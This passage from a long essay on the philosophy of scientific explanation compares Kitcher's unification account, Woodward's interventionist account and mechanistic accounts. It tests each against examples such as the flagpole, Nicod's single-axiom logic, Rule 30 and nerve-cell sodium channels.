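Here *m* is the mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *k* the stiffness of the spring. A stone dropped from 20 meters lands after about two seconds, while a one-kilogram weight on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per meter moves back and forth once about every 0.63 seconds. The two motions look different, but someone who has learned to derive one has learned most of what it takes to derive the other. Kitcher thinks that knowing a theory consists in having absorbed its patterns of derivation. Students who can recite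 Newton's laws but can't do the textbook exercises haven't yet absorbed them.

Kitcher calls one pattern more stringent than another if it restricts its instances more. He then considers everything a scientific community accepts at a given time, and all the ways of deriving some of it from the rest. The best way yields the most conclusions from the fewest and most stringent patterns. He calls the resulting set of arguments the explanatory store, and he counts an argument as an explanation if it belongs to the store. People may not apply a pattern selectively, so anyone who accepts an argument for the path of Mars must also accept the argument for Venus that follows the same pattern. Kitcher gives no formula for weighing the three factors against one another, and he allows that for some bodies of belief there may be no definite answer about which set is best.

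Ducheyne doubts that Newton's explanations fit the account. At the harbor of Batsha, in what is now Vietnam, the water stays still on the day after the Moon crosses the equator. Newton supposed that two equal tides reach the harbor by different channels, six hours apart, and cancel each other out. Other harbors require other suppositions, and Ducheyne concludes that Newton's explanations rely on causes and follow no standard argument pattern. A defender of the account can answer that the letters in a pattern are meant to be filled in differently for different cases. But the example shows how much of an explanation can lie in what replaces the letters, which Kitcher's count leaves out.

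### What unification economizes

On Kitcher's account, scientists try to use few patterns of argument across a whole body of knowledge. No single argument has to be short, and some of his best examples get longer as they improve. Suppose a chemist asks why water always contains hydrogen and oxygen in a weight ratio of one to eight. The simplest pattern takes the formula H₂O and the atomic weights 1 and 16 as premises, and derives the ratio 2 × 1 to 1 × 16. Chemists later derived such formulas from the valences of the elements, then the valences from the arrangement of electrons in shells, and finally the shells from quantum mechanics (though the mathematics is manageable only in the simplest cases). At each stage a former premise became a conclusion, so the argument grew. Kitcher counts the longer argument as a deeper explanation because the added steps apply to a great many compounds.

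Judging an explanation by program length can give a different result from judging it by unification. A physicist who calculates 1,000 coin tosses from a long record of speeds and spins explains nothing about the sequence by Chaitin's standard, but explains every toss by Kitcher's, because the arguments apply patterns from mechanics that scientists need anyway for stones and planets. The length of a two-part description includes both the rule and the data it leaves open, whereas Kitcher counts only the patterns, each as one however many symbols it takes to write down. Conversely, a zip file of an astronomical catalog is short but explains nothing by Kitcher's standard, because it contains no argument for why a planet is where it is.

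On Kitcher's account, the better explanation is sometimes also the shorter one. Suppose that for a century a city's hospitals record about 1.04 boys born for every girl. A complete causal history would describe every conception and pregnancy. Kitcher prefers an evolutionary explanation: natural selection favors roughly equal numbers of males and females at reproductive age, and more males die before reaching it, so more must be born. This argument is much shorter than the causal history, but Kitcher prefers it because it connects the city with other large human populations. He leaves open whether the complete history counts as an explanation at all.

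On Kitcher's account, only arguments in the best available set explain anything, so an older, less unified theory has no explanatory power, even if its conclusions are true and scientists still find it useful. Roche and Sober endorse the philosopher James Woodward's objection that this makes explanation "winner-takes-all". Wilkenfeld's comparative account avoids this result because it allows understanding to come in degrees.

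### The flagpole and its shadow

When the Sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-meter flagpole casts a ten-meter shadow on level ground. Someone who knows the Sun's position and the laws of light can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. Both derivations meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, but only the first seems to explain its conclusion. Program length doesn't distinguish them either, since the two calculations are about equally long.

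Causal theorists answer that the pole's height affects the shadow and not the other way around. Kitcher can't start from that claim, because he thinks people's causal beliefs derive from the explanatory patterns their community has built up. He points out that scientists already have a pattern for explaining the sizes of things such as flagpoles, mountains, stars and organisms. They trace how the object came into being and what has happened to it since. Explaining sizes by shadows as well would add a pattern but no new conclusions, and if scientists used only shadows, they couldn't explain the sizes of objects in the dark.

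A critic can reply that even an object in the dark is disposed to cast a shadow of a certain length if someone lights it. Kitcher answers that different objects would need different changes before they could cast one. A thin sheet of glass would need an opaque coating, a star would need something to block its own light, and the lining of an embryo's gut would have to be unrolled. The supposedly single disposition is therefore a long list of different ones joined by "or", and Kitcher doesn't count such a list as one pattern.

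Kitcher's reply works because the shadow pattern is either narrower than its rival or an artificial patchwork, but it doesn't help when the reverse argument is just as broad and natural. For example, astronomers can use Newton's laws and the present state of the solar system to calculate last year's eclipses as well as next year's. Most people would say that earlier positions explain later ones, not the other way around. But the two kinds of calculation have the same scope, so counting patterns gives no reason to prefer either.

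Kitcher can, however, account for similar asymmetries in mathematics, where nothing causes anything. A group is a set with an operation similar to multiplication. For finite groups, mathematicians can start from the existence of an identity element and inverses and prove that division gives a unique answer wherever it is possible, or they can prove the first from the second. They regard the first route as more natural. Kitcher's explanation is that only the first route also works for infinite groups.

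### Spurious unification

If the only goal were to derive many conclusions from few patterns, the best pattern would be "α, therefore α", which yields every accepted truth because α can be any sentence. "God wants α, and whatever God wants is the case, therefore α" does the same. Kitcher raised this problem himself in 1981 and answered it by also requiring stringency, which means that a pattern must restrict what can be substituted into it. These two patterns allow any sentence, so they would have fitted the facts equally well if the facts had been completely different. Newton's pattern allows only bodies, forces and motions that stand in a particular mathematical relation.

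A pattern made by combining two others is harder to exclude. Suppose a magician casts a spell on some table salt, and the salt then dissolves in water. One could derive this from the true generalization that all hexed salt dissolves in water. Kitcher replies that chemists derive the dissolving of both hexed and ordinary salt from molecular structure, so the hexing argument is either too narrow or superfluous. But someone could invent a predicate that means "either hexed, or unhexed and made of sodium chloride" and claim to have a single pattern for all salt. Kitcher therefore requires the predicates in a pattern to be projectable, meaning that observed cases can support conclusions about new ones. The invented predicate fails this requirement because observing hexed salt dissolve provides no evidence about the chemistry of unhexed salt.

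This requirement serves the same purpose as fixing a programming language before measuring compression, since a rigged vocabulary could make anything look simple. But Kitcher can't freeze the vocabulary entirely, because some of the greatest unifications in science changed it. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, brought light and electromagnetic radiation together as transverse waves traveling at a single speed. Kitcher permits such changes when there are no strong standing arguments against them. In the 1920s Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift would have unified much of geology and the study of past life and climates, but geologists rejected the theory because they had what seemed a compelling argument that continents couldn't move. On Kitcher's account, they didn't have to ignore that argument for the sake of unification.

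### Logic with a single connective

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 1993 that greater unification can make a subject harder to understand. His example was the Sheffer stroke, a logical connective, written here as *p* ↑ *q*, that means "not both *p* and *q*". It can replace all the usual connectives of propositional logic. "Not *p*" becomes *p* ↑ *p*, and "if *p* then *q*" becomes *p* ↑ (*q* ↑ *q*).

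A common textbook system for this logic uses "not", "if … then", one rule of inference and three axioms. In 1917 Jean Nicod showed that one connective, one rule and one axiom are enough:

(*p* ↑ (*q* ↑ *r*)) ↑ ((*t* ↑ (*t* ↑ *t*)) ↑ ((*s* ↑ *q*) ↑ ((*p* ↑ *s*) ↑ (*p* ↑ *s*))))

Both systems yield the same theorems, once translated, but hardly anyone would choose to learn logic from Nicod's. In Nicod's notation, the first textbook axiom, "if *p*, then if *q* then *p*", becomes *p* ↑ ((*q* ↑ (*p* ↑ *p*)) ↑ (*q* ↑ (*p* ↑ *p*))). The fellow student Wilkenfeld describes, who memorized a whole proof, was studying a system with the stroke as its only connective.

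The example is a clear problem for anyone who equates understanding with having fewer basic assumptions. It is also awkward for Chaitin, because Nicod's axiom is shorter than the three textbook axioms combined (23 letters and connectives against 27, not counting brackets). Kitcher can reply more easily, since he counts patterns of argument rather than axioms. Logicians reuse strategies such as proof by cases across many theorems, and a system with a single axiom doesn't obviously require fewer of them. But Kitcher's criteria don't include ease of use, so if the stroke system did need fewer patterns, he would have to call it more explanatory.

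### Long calculations and isolated systems

Rule 30 does fairly well under Kitcher's account, because one pattern of argument works for the color of every cell and for all 256 rules of this kind. The argument starts from a rule, a first row and a row number, and applies the rule until it reaches that row. However, Kitcher requires an argument to have as many lines as its pattern, so writing out every update would require a new pattern for each row. His treatment of evolution suggests a way around this. To explain why two species share a trait inherited from a common ancestor, he uses one step of mathematical induction to cover a line of descent of any length. A single step could likewise cover any number of updates.

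The trillion updates needed to reach the millionth row therefore don't count against the explanation, but someone still has to carry them out. Kitcher holds that an ideal explanation shows how the premises yield the conclusion, so the rule and the first black cell are only part of it. Because of computational irreducibility, the explanation takes a lot of computation to produce, but it is no less an explanation for that.

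Conversely, suppose a system shares no pattern with anything else. If we treat its behavior as a single fact, an argument that applies only to that fact replaces one thing to accept with another, even if the argument is one line long. On Kitcher's account, the argument then explains nothing, while Chaitin would accept any theory much shorter than the behavior. But this result depends on how we divide up what is to be explained. If we count each of the system's million states as a separate fact, and one pattern yields them all, that pattern unifies many facts within the system.

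Roche and Sober give a case in which unification seems irrelevant. A rose and a fire hydrant are both red, and the right explanation cites separate causes. This counts against the idea that explaining two facts together must unify them. It is a weaker objection to Kitcher's view, because the arguments about the rose's pigment and the hydrant's paint can each follow a pattern that covers many other flowers and painted objects.

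Kitcher accepts that some events have no explanation. Suppose that each electron fired at a barrier has a 90 percent chance of bouncing back and a 10 percent chance of passing through. Physicists can derive these probabilities from quantum mechanics, but if someone asks why one electron passed through when another bounced back, Kitcher answers that it happened by chance. He says the same of the electron that bounced back, even though that outcome was more likely.

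The philosopher David Lewis raised the more general worry that the world might not be unified at all. Its basic causes might have little in common, and the most economical set of arguments might leave some of them out. Kitcher replies that no causal truths are independent of the search for order. He holds that correct explanations are those that would remain in the explanatory store if science developed rationally without end. He allows that even this final store might need a great many patterns, but not that it could omit a real cause. Anyone who thinks a cause could operate just once, in a way that fits no wider pattern, will want an account of explanation that starts from causes.

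## The view that to explain is to say what would change the outcome

A gardener who wants to know why a plant grew tall can give it less water and see what happens. The answer would be useful even if no other plant responded to water in the same way. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) bases a theory of causes and explanations on experiments like this one. In this theory, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, and an explanation shows how an outcome would have been different if its causes had been different.

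### Interventions and what-if questions

Not every change is an intervention. Woodward's definition has four conditions, which for the effect of water on a plant's height come to this:

1. The intervention changes how much water the plant gets.
2. While it lasts, it alone fixes that amount, so rain, for example, no longer matters.
3. It affects the plant's height only through the water. Using a high-pressure hose that damages the plant would break this condition, as Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) point out in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*.
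4. It is independent of the other causes of height. A gardener who gave the most water to the plants in the sunniest spots would break this condition.

A randomized experiment is the standard example of an intervention. The conditions for an intervention mention causes, so someone who lacks the idea of causation can't learn it from them. Woodward accepts this, but the circularity is harmless, because you can check that a change in watering meets the conditions without knowing whether water affects a plant's height.

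An explanation also doesn't require anyone to be able to make the change. Woodward (2000) explained that what matters is whether a relationship correctly describes what would happen if someone made it. Physicists can therefore explain the tides by the Moon's position, although nobody can move the Moon.

For Hitchcock and Woodward, an explanation consists of the actual values of some cause variables and a generalization that connects them with the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of the electric field near a long, straight, evenly charged wire. Its strength is

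*E* = *λ* / (2π*ε*₀*r*),

where *λ* is the charge per unit of length, *r* is the distance from the wire and *ε*₀ is a constant. With the actual charge and distance, a physicist can derive the actual field. The same formula shows that twice the charge would give twice the field, and that twice the distance would give half of it. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, Intervention*, described these as answers to "what if things had been different" questions, and he thinks that an explanation has to supply some.

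A derivation from true premises can fail to explain its conclusion. Suppose Jones, a man, takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the conclusion follows. But Jones wouldn't become pregnant if he stopped taking them either, so the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant.

The account handles the flagpole just as easily. Lengthening the pole lengthens its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole. The account also handles the eclipses, where counting patterns of argument gave no reason to prefer one direction. If something had pushed the Moon off course yesterday, that would have changed next year's eclipses but not last year's.

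### What makes an explanation deeper

A generalization is invariant under an intervention if it still holds when someone makes that intervention. On this account, a generalization can explain without being a law of nature or free of exceptions, but it must hold under at least some interventions that would change the outcome. Hooke's law, that the force of a spring is proportional to how far it is stretched, can explain because it holds for moderate stretches, even though it fails when the spring is pulled too far. Generalizations that meet this requirement differ in how much they explain.

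Hitchcock and Woodward measure this depth by the range of interventions under which a generalization holds. According to Galileo's law, an object dropped from a height of *h* meters lands after *t* seconds, where *h* = 4.9*t*². A stone dropped from 20 meters therefore takes about two seconds. From Newton's laws, physicists can derive a formula that also contains the planet's mass *M* and radius *R*. For drops that are short compared with the radius, it is

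*h* = *GMt*² / (2*R*²),

where *G* is the gravitational constant. With the figures for Mars, the stone takes about 3.3 seconds. Galileo's law gives no answer for Mars, or for an Earth with a different mass, so Newton's explanation is deeper.

Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one generalization can be more invariant than another. For example, it may give more accurate values, hold over a wider range, or depend less on how someone makes the change. A generalization that predicts a plant's height from the total water it gets in a season depends on how the water is given, because a plant that gets it all on the last day won't grow much taller. Hitchcock and Woodward think the most fundamental improvement is to turn a background condition into an explicit variable, as Newton did with the Earth's mass and radius.

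On this view, a generalization does not explain better just because it applies to more things. The microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 3 kelvins in every region of the universe, but some proponents doubt that any well-defined intervention would test this generalization, so on their account it explains nothing. They also imagine one neural circuit found in animals from snails to humans, and another found in a single species of snail. If the generalizations about the two circuits hold under the same interventions, they explain equally well. This view can also accept a cause that fits no wider pattern, which was a problem for Kitcher.

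Friedman had trouble ruling out laws made by joining unrelated laws. Hitchcock and Woodward need only one step to deny that such laws explain any better than the laws they combine. Joining the Boyle–Charles law to Galileo's law adds information about gases, but none about what would change the time of a fall.

The joined law is longer than Galileo's, but they object to it for other reasons. Length isn't among Woodward's conditions or on the list of seven, and many of the improvements on the list make a generalization longer. Hitchcock and Woodward start with a simple equation that predicts a plant's height from the total water and fertilizer it gets. To improve it, they suggest replacing total water with a separate variable for each week's water, which turns one variable into 20 in a 20-week season. Geneticists similarly extend the Hardy–Weinberg law, which relates gene frequencies to the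 frequencies of gene combinations in the next generation, by adding terms for migration, mutation and fitness.

### Flipping cells in Rule 30

Rule 30 is a good test of the account because anyone can change a starting cell and run the rule again. When the rule runs on a computer, changing a bit in memory is an ordinary physical intervention. In the abstract pattern, later cells depend on the starting cells mathematically, and many philosophers would deny that this dependence is causal. But Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that non-causal explanations also answer what-if questions, so such questions make sense in both cases.

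The color of a cell after 1,000 steps depends on three cells in the row before, five in the row before that, and so on back to 2,001 cells in the starting row. Finding the color from those cells requires updating 1,999 cells in the next row, then 1,997, and so on down to one, for a total of exactly one million updates. To learn what would have happened if one of the starting cells had been different, one generally has to flip that cell and repeat about the same number of updates.

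The leftmost of the 2,001 cells is an exception, because flipping it always flips the outcome. Each new cell is left XOR (center OR right), so flipping the left input always flips the result. The leftmost starting cell can reach the outcome by only one route, on which it is the left input at every step. The same thing happens in three steps from a single black cell, where the outcome depends on seven starting cells:

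```
Original     Leftmost cell flipped
0001000      1001000
 01110        11110
  100          000
   1            0
```

In each row, only the leftmost cell differs. After 1,000 steps the pattern between the two ends is too complicated to follow by eye, but the same argument applies. Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz (2026), in *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30*, prove the claim for any number of steps and for every rule of this kind in which flipping the left input always flips the result.

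The rightmost cell also has only one route to the outcome, but it is the right-hand input at every step, and that input makes no difference when the center cell is black. Changing the rightmost cell therefore changes the outcome only if 1,000 particular cells are all white. If the starting row is random, each of those cells is independently black or white with equal probability, so the chance is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

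For the cells in between, Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz estimated how often a flip changes the outcome, using 5,000 random starting rows at each of several lengths, up to 20 steps. Flipping a cell to the left of center changed the outcome about half the time, and flipping a cell to the right did so less often the farther away it was. These are also short answers to what-if questions, but they are only statistical. Finding out what flipping the 400th cell would do in a given row still requires running the rule, unless somebody finds a shortcut.

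The rule and the starting row together imply the answers to all these questions. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, thinks an explanation must also display the dependence, for example by giving a derivation or solving the equations. The physicist Richard Feynman had helped create the theory that describes electrons, but in the mid-1950s he said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurs. It probably followed from that theory in principle, but John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer won a Nobel Prize for showing what it depends on.

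By this standard, the short proof about the leftmost cell explains part of what the outcome depends on, but most of the other cells can be explained only by a run. Woodward adds that a derivation can show a dependence even if no human can follow it, so a printout of a million updates would count as an explanation. This is almost the opposite of Chaitin's view, in which the short program is the whole theory and the run is not part of it.

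### A complete table of interventions

If length doesn't matter, it seems that a bare list could be an explanation. For example, a sealed box might have ten switches and a lamp. Someone could try all 1,024 settings of the switches and record whether the lamp lights for each. The resulting table would show what the lamp would do at any setting. Hitchcock and Woodward require a function from causes to outcome, but they don't restrict how it is written down. The table is as long as the behavior it is meant to explain, and many people would say that it only describes that behavior.

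The objection is strong, but the table is more than a record of what the lamp has done. It covers settings that nobody may ever use again, and whoever has it can turn the lamp on and off at will. A record of ordinary use might not allow this, because if the person at the switches always used the same few settings, nobody could tell from the record which switches mattered.

Invariance excludes some tables. Hitchcock and Woodward consider a doctored version of Galileo's law:

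*h* + (*h* − *h*₀)(*h* − *h*₁)…(*h* − *h*ₙ) = *at*².

At each of the heights *h*₀ to *h*ₙ, one of the brackets is zero and the formula agrees with Galileo's. At nearly every other height it is wrong. They compare the formula to a broken watch, which shows the right time twice a day, and suggest that an explanatory generalization should hold for all values in some neighborhood of the actual one. A list of falling times for 20 separate heights doesn't meet this requirement without a rule for the heights in between. No finite list can include every value of a continuous quantity, so an explanation has to cover infinitely many cases with a finite number of symbols.

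Switches have no positions in between, however, and neither do the cells of Rule 30. For the box, a defender of invariance can at best argue that the table is shallow because it holds only while the wiring stays the same. An engineer with a circuit diagram could also work out what would happen if someone cut a wire, and so has a deeper explanation. This is a good reason to prefer the diagram, but it has nothing to do with brevity. If the box contained 20 wires, a table that also covered every combination of cuts would have about a billion rows, and it would answer questions about cut wires as well as the diagram does.

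### Choosing the variables

Woodward's work on how to choose variables seems more likely to support a requirement of brevity. The standard example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, is a pigeon that pecks only at red targets and is shown a scarlet one. It seems better to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet. Yablo argues that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to bring the effect about and no more. If explanations must meet this standard, a table with 1,024 rows and only two possible results probably fails because it contains unnecessary detail.

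In 2010 Woodward proposed a version of proportionality that would have had this consequence. It required a description of the cause to give accurate information about when the effect would be different, and no other information, so that different states of the cause always went with different effects. Two objections persuaded him to change it. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagined a quantity *Y* that equals 6 when *X* is 3 and also when *X* is 22. *X* = 3 is a perfectly good explanation of *Y* = 6, even though *X* = 22 would have had the same result. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, described the target with a variable that has only two values, scarlet and cyan. This description passes both parts of the test, since the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, but it leaves out every other color.

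In 2018, Woodward put forward a different version, in which people should, other things being equal, prefer the explanation that more fully represents what the effect depends on. The problem with "scarlet" in this version is that it leaves out the fact that the pigeon would also have pecked at maroon.

Woodward applies this version to a list of all the shades in the spectrum, with a note of which ones make the pigeon peck. He concludes that the list is less economical than the word "red" but captures the dependence just as well. Proportionality permits coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with one that tracks only larger-scale features, but it doesn't require it. (Michael Strevens's theory, by contrast, strips from a causal story whatever the outcome didn't need.)

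Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* goes further and defends the extra detail. A picture weighing 32 pounds falls from a hook that can hold 20. One explanation gives the exact weight and adds that anything over 20 pounds falls. Another uses a two-valued variable for whether the picture weighs more than 20 pounds. Hitchcock prefers the exact weight because it also helps in working out what the picture will cost to ship and whether one person can lift it. In a reply, Woodward agreed that Hitchcock's explanation captures the dependence equally well. He held that nobody has to give more detail than the effect depends on, though there may be nothing wrong with doing so.

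Woodward sides with the longer description in one of the disputes over the pigeon. Suppose that tickling the pigeon or stimulating its brain also makes it peck. Franklin-Hall argued that proportionality would then favor combining all the causes into one, "red target or tickling or stimulation", which explains very little about why the pigeon pecked. Woodward answers that three separate variables represent more of the facts. For example, a blindfold would block the effect of the color but not the effect of the tickling.

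Franklin-Hall objects more broadly that, on this account, the best explanation is always the one with the most detailed physics, because a description of every particle includes more of what an outcome depends on. If she is right, the best explanation is the longest one available. Woodward replies with the example of a gas. Given its temperature and volume, further differences in the positions and speeds of the molecules make almost no difference to its pressure. We could therefore answer hardly any more questions about the pressure with the molecular description than with the short one, and nobody could write the molecular description out. Woodward claims only that the short explanation would be no worse if both were available.

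The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff used the term "model chaos" for a world in which engineers would have to model the quarks in a bulldozer to predict what it will do. A single cell of Rule 30 after 1,000 steps seems to be a similar case, because nobody knows of a summary of the starting row that would make its individual cells irrelevant, the way temperature makes individual molecules irrelevant. If no such summary exists, any full explanation of that cell has to be long, even on Woodward's account.

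Scientists also choose variables for reasons unrelated to brevity or proportionality. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (2025) defends choices that reflect what scientists can measure and which modeling techniques they have.

### How brevity returns

Suppose the lamp on the box lights exactly when an odd number of switches are up. That sentence and the table with 1,024 rows answer the same questions over the same range, so by Hitchcock and Woodward's measure they are equally deep. Almost everyone would still rather have the sentence. It makes it obvious that flipping any one switch changes the lamp, while someone using the table would have to check row after row to learn this.

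A defender of the account can say that both people have an explanation and that one of them has a better one. The account allows for this, but its own measure of depth doesn't rank the sentence above the table. That ranking requires another standard, and Woodward leaves room for one. He accepts that complexity counts against a model, in addition to counting how many questions it answers, and he finds a preference for fewer adjustable parameters plausible, other things being equal. In *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, Gebharter and Eronen (2023) also measure explanatory power by the range of what-if questions an explanation answers, but they acknowledge other dimensions. Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski had proposed several in 2010, including how easily people can follow an explanation. Brevity can therefore make one of two otherwise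 equal explanations better, but an account doesn't have to be brief to be an explanation.

The case for requiring a shorter explanation is stronger in large systems, because Woodward requires an explanation to display how the outcome depends on other factors. With 2,001 switches, the sentence about odd numbers stays the same, but the number of rows in the table is 603 digits long. A complete table for the 2,001 starting cells of Rule 30 would be the same size. Nobody could write out either table, or one for a large neural network or a whole market, where people can also intervene. In such systems, an explanation can display a dependence in full only if the dependence can be stated much more briefly than in a table.

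Unlike the length requirement, this limit depends on how much anyone can write down. The table for ten switches is well within the limit, although it is no shorter than the behavior it explains.

A lamp could depend on ten switches in 2¹⁰²⁴ ways. By the counting argument for strings, fewer than 1 in 512 of these have a description even ten bits shorter than the full table of switch settings and results. Chaitin would therefore say that for nearly all possible boxes, the lamp's behavior has no explanation. Woodward's account implies that the table explains why the lamp is on, though not very deeply, even if the box has no pattern, and that tracing the wires inside the box would give a deeper explanation.

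## The view that to explain is to trace the mechanism, however long

An electrician who opens the sealed box can follow the current from each switch to the lamp and see how the parts work together. Many philosophers of biology think that explaining a phenomenon means describing its mechanism in this way, and that a long mechanism may need a long description.

In 1996 Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism as a system whose parts interact according to causal laws, arguably the first modern definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, left out the laws because molecular biologists rarely have any to cite. No law describes how proteins bind to DNA, for instance. They define mechanisms as entities (such as molecules) and activities (such as binding, bending and opening) organized so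 that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. Biologists "explain *why* by explaining *how*", as Bechtel and Abrahamsen put it in *Explanation: A Mechanist Alternative*.

### How sodium gets into a nerve cell

The inside of a resting nerve cell is about 70 millivolts more negative than the fluid outside. When a signal spreads along the cell, sodium ions enter and briefly make the inside positive, by up to about 50 millivolts. They come in through sodium channels, which are proteins that span the cell's membrane. One part of the channel is shaped like a corkscrew and has evenly spaced positive charges. Another part is a hairpin turn with charges of its own. Machamer and colleagues describe four steps:

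1. The spreading signal makes the inside of the cell less negative, which pushes the positive charges in the corkscrew outward.
2. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore.
3. The protein bends and the hairpins move into the pore, where their charges make it selective for sodium.
4. Sodium ions move into the cell by diffusion and electrical attraction, and the inside becomes more positive.

The arrangement matters as much as the parts. The corkscrew-shaped part of the protein has to sit in the membrane, where the voltage can act on it. If the protein were floating loose in the cell, it would let no sodium in. There also has to be more sodium outside the cell than inside.

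Each of these steps has a mechanism of its own, so someone could go on to explain why like charges repel. Molecular biologists usually stop earlier, at activities such as turning, chemical bonding and diffusion, and rarely go down to quantum mechanics. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out", and they think the stopping point depends on what a field treats as unproblematic at the time. Stopping there keeps explanations from growing forever, but researchers don't choose the stopping point based on the explanation's length.

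In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver added a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change the behavior of the whole, and triggering that behavior should change the part. Sodium channels pass this test because pufferfish poison blocks them and stops the nerve signal, and stimulating the cell makes them open.

### Sketches and complete descriptions

A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps from start to finish. If biologists write A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and an arrow is a gap if nobody can say what that activity is. Machamer and colleagues call a description with such gaps a mechanism sketch. They contrast it with a schema, which omits only detail that biologists already know how to supply.

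In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed where the energy comes from and where in the cell the protein forms, but not how the protein's amino acids get into the right order. James Watson's 1954 diagram included that step. He proposed that RNA contains holes of different shapes, each of which fits a particular amino acid. This was wrong. DNA differs greatly between species, but the RNA in ribosomes, where cells assemble proteins, hardly differs, so it couldn't have the right holes for so many different proteins. Biologists later found that a separate molecule, messenger RNA, carries the order from the DNA, and that smaller RNAs bring the amino acids and pair with the messenger RNA by weak chemical bonds.

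The full account is much longer than either diagram. But biologists also have a schema for it, DNA → RNA → protein, which is only a few characters long and holds for nearly every species. Mechanists therefore have both short and long descriptions, and they disagree about which explain better.

Much of that disagreement concerns a model that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. They described the flow of sodium into a nerve cell with the equation

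*I* = *g* *m*³*h* (*V* − *E*),

where *I* is the current, *g* the largest possible conductance, *V* the voltage across the membrane and *E* the voltage at which there would be no net flow. The quantities *m* and *h* vary between 0 and 1 as the voltage changes. If *m* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.6, for example, sodium flows at 7.5 percent of the maximum conductance. Together with similar equations for other ions, this reproduces the nerve signal very accurately, although Hodgkin and Huxley knew little about channels.

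Craver argues that Hodgkin and Huxley's model was at best a sketch and became an explanation only as researchers found out how the channels work. Hodgkin and Huxley themselves were reluctant to call it an explanation. Arnon Levy disagrees with Craver, because he thinks the model leaves out the molecules on purpose and explains the behavior of the whole cell as the combined result of many small events, whatever those events consist of.

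### Does more detail always help?

If a sketch improves as biologists fill it in, the best explanation would seem to contain every detail of the mechanism. Critics object that scientists leave details out all the time. Craver denies holding the view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy, and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit details.

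That answer still treats the long version as the ideal and the short one as a convenience. Craver and David Kaplan gave a better answer in 2020. They argued that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the contrast someone wants to explain. Explaining why a nerve cell fired now rather than a millisecond later requires details about the speed of its channels that aren't needed to explain why it fired rather than staying at rest. An explanation is complete when it includes everything relevant to its contrast.

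In *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, Krickel, de Bruin and Douw use this idea to defend explanations that mention hardly any parts. Their example is a 2017 study of Alzheimer's disease by Yu and colleagues, who treated the brain as a network of 90 regions and measured how closely the activity of each pair of regions was synchronized in five frequency bands. The hubs, which are the regions with the most connections in healthy people, were the most disrupted in patients, and patients whose hubs had lost more of their central position did worse on cognitive tests. Krickel and colleagues argue that network explanations like this can be complete, and that replacing the network terms with details about the parts doesn't improve them. The results are only correlations so far, so damage to the hubs may not explain the decline. If it does, describing every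 neuron might add nothing to the explanation.

Levy and William Bechtel make a similar case for organization. Suppose that protein X switches on the gene for protein Y, and that gene Z turns on only when X and Y are both present. A short burst of X ends before enough Y has built up, so Z stays off. A longer burst turns Z on after a delay. The bacterium *E. coli* has a circuit like this that keeps genes for digesting a sugar switched off during brief signals. The explanation depends on how the parts affect one another and holds for any molecules connected in the same way, so naming the molecules doesn't help us understand why short bursts fail to turn Z on.

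### Removing what made no difference

In his 2008 book *Depth*, Michael Strevens turned the idea of leaving out irrelevant detail into a procedure. The explainer starts with a true description of an event's causes that is detailed enough to imply that the event happens. The derivation must follow the way the causes actually produced the event. The explainer then removes a detail or makes it vaguer. If the rest still implies the event, that detail made no difference. This continues until any further cut would break the derivation, and the description that remains is the explanation.

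An explanation of why a 32-pound picture fell from a hook that can hold 20 pounds can leave out the color of the wall and the slight gravitational pull of Mars. It can't leave out the weight entirely, but it can replace "32 pounds" with "more than 20 pounds". Woodward would allow this replacement without requiring it, while Strevens considers it part of what makes the description an explanation.

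On its own, the procedure would allow descriptions that are too vague. "The picture was too heavy or somebody cut the wire" is vaguer still and also implies that the picture fell. Strevens therefore requires that all the situations a description covers involve the same kind of causal process. This rules out the example, because overloading a hook is a different process from cutting a wire.

This differs from the length requirement because Strevens wants an explanation to be shorter than the full causal story, not shorter than the explanandum. The explanandum "The picture fell" is three words long, and any statement about the weight and the hook is longer. A vaguer description is also not always shorter. "More than 20 pounds" takes more words than "32 pounds", and it is more informative, since readers can work out from it that a 25-pound picture would have fallen too.

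Strevens's procedure doesn't guarantee a short result either. In Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz's short runs of Rule 30, flipping a cell to the left of center changed the outcome about half the time. If that also holds over 1,000 steps, about 500 of the 1,000 cells on that side of a typical starting row would change the outcome if flipped. The procedure would have to keep all of them, because removing any one would leave the outcome undetermined, and Craver and Kaplan's standard would keep them too.

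### Bedau's explanations without shortcuts

The philosopher Mark Bedau goes furthest in rejecting the length requirement. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if someone who knew everything about the system's small parts and their rules could derive the property, but only by simulation, updating every part step by step until the property appears. Even a calculator with superhuman speed would have to go through the same steps. Such an explanation is complete, even though nobody can make it shorter.

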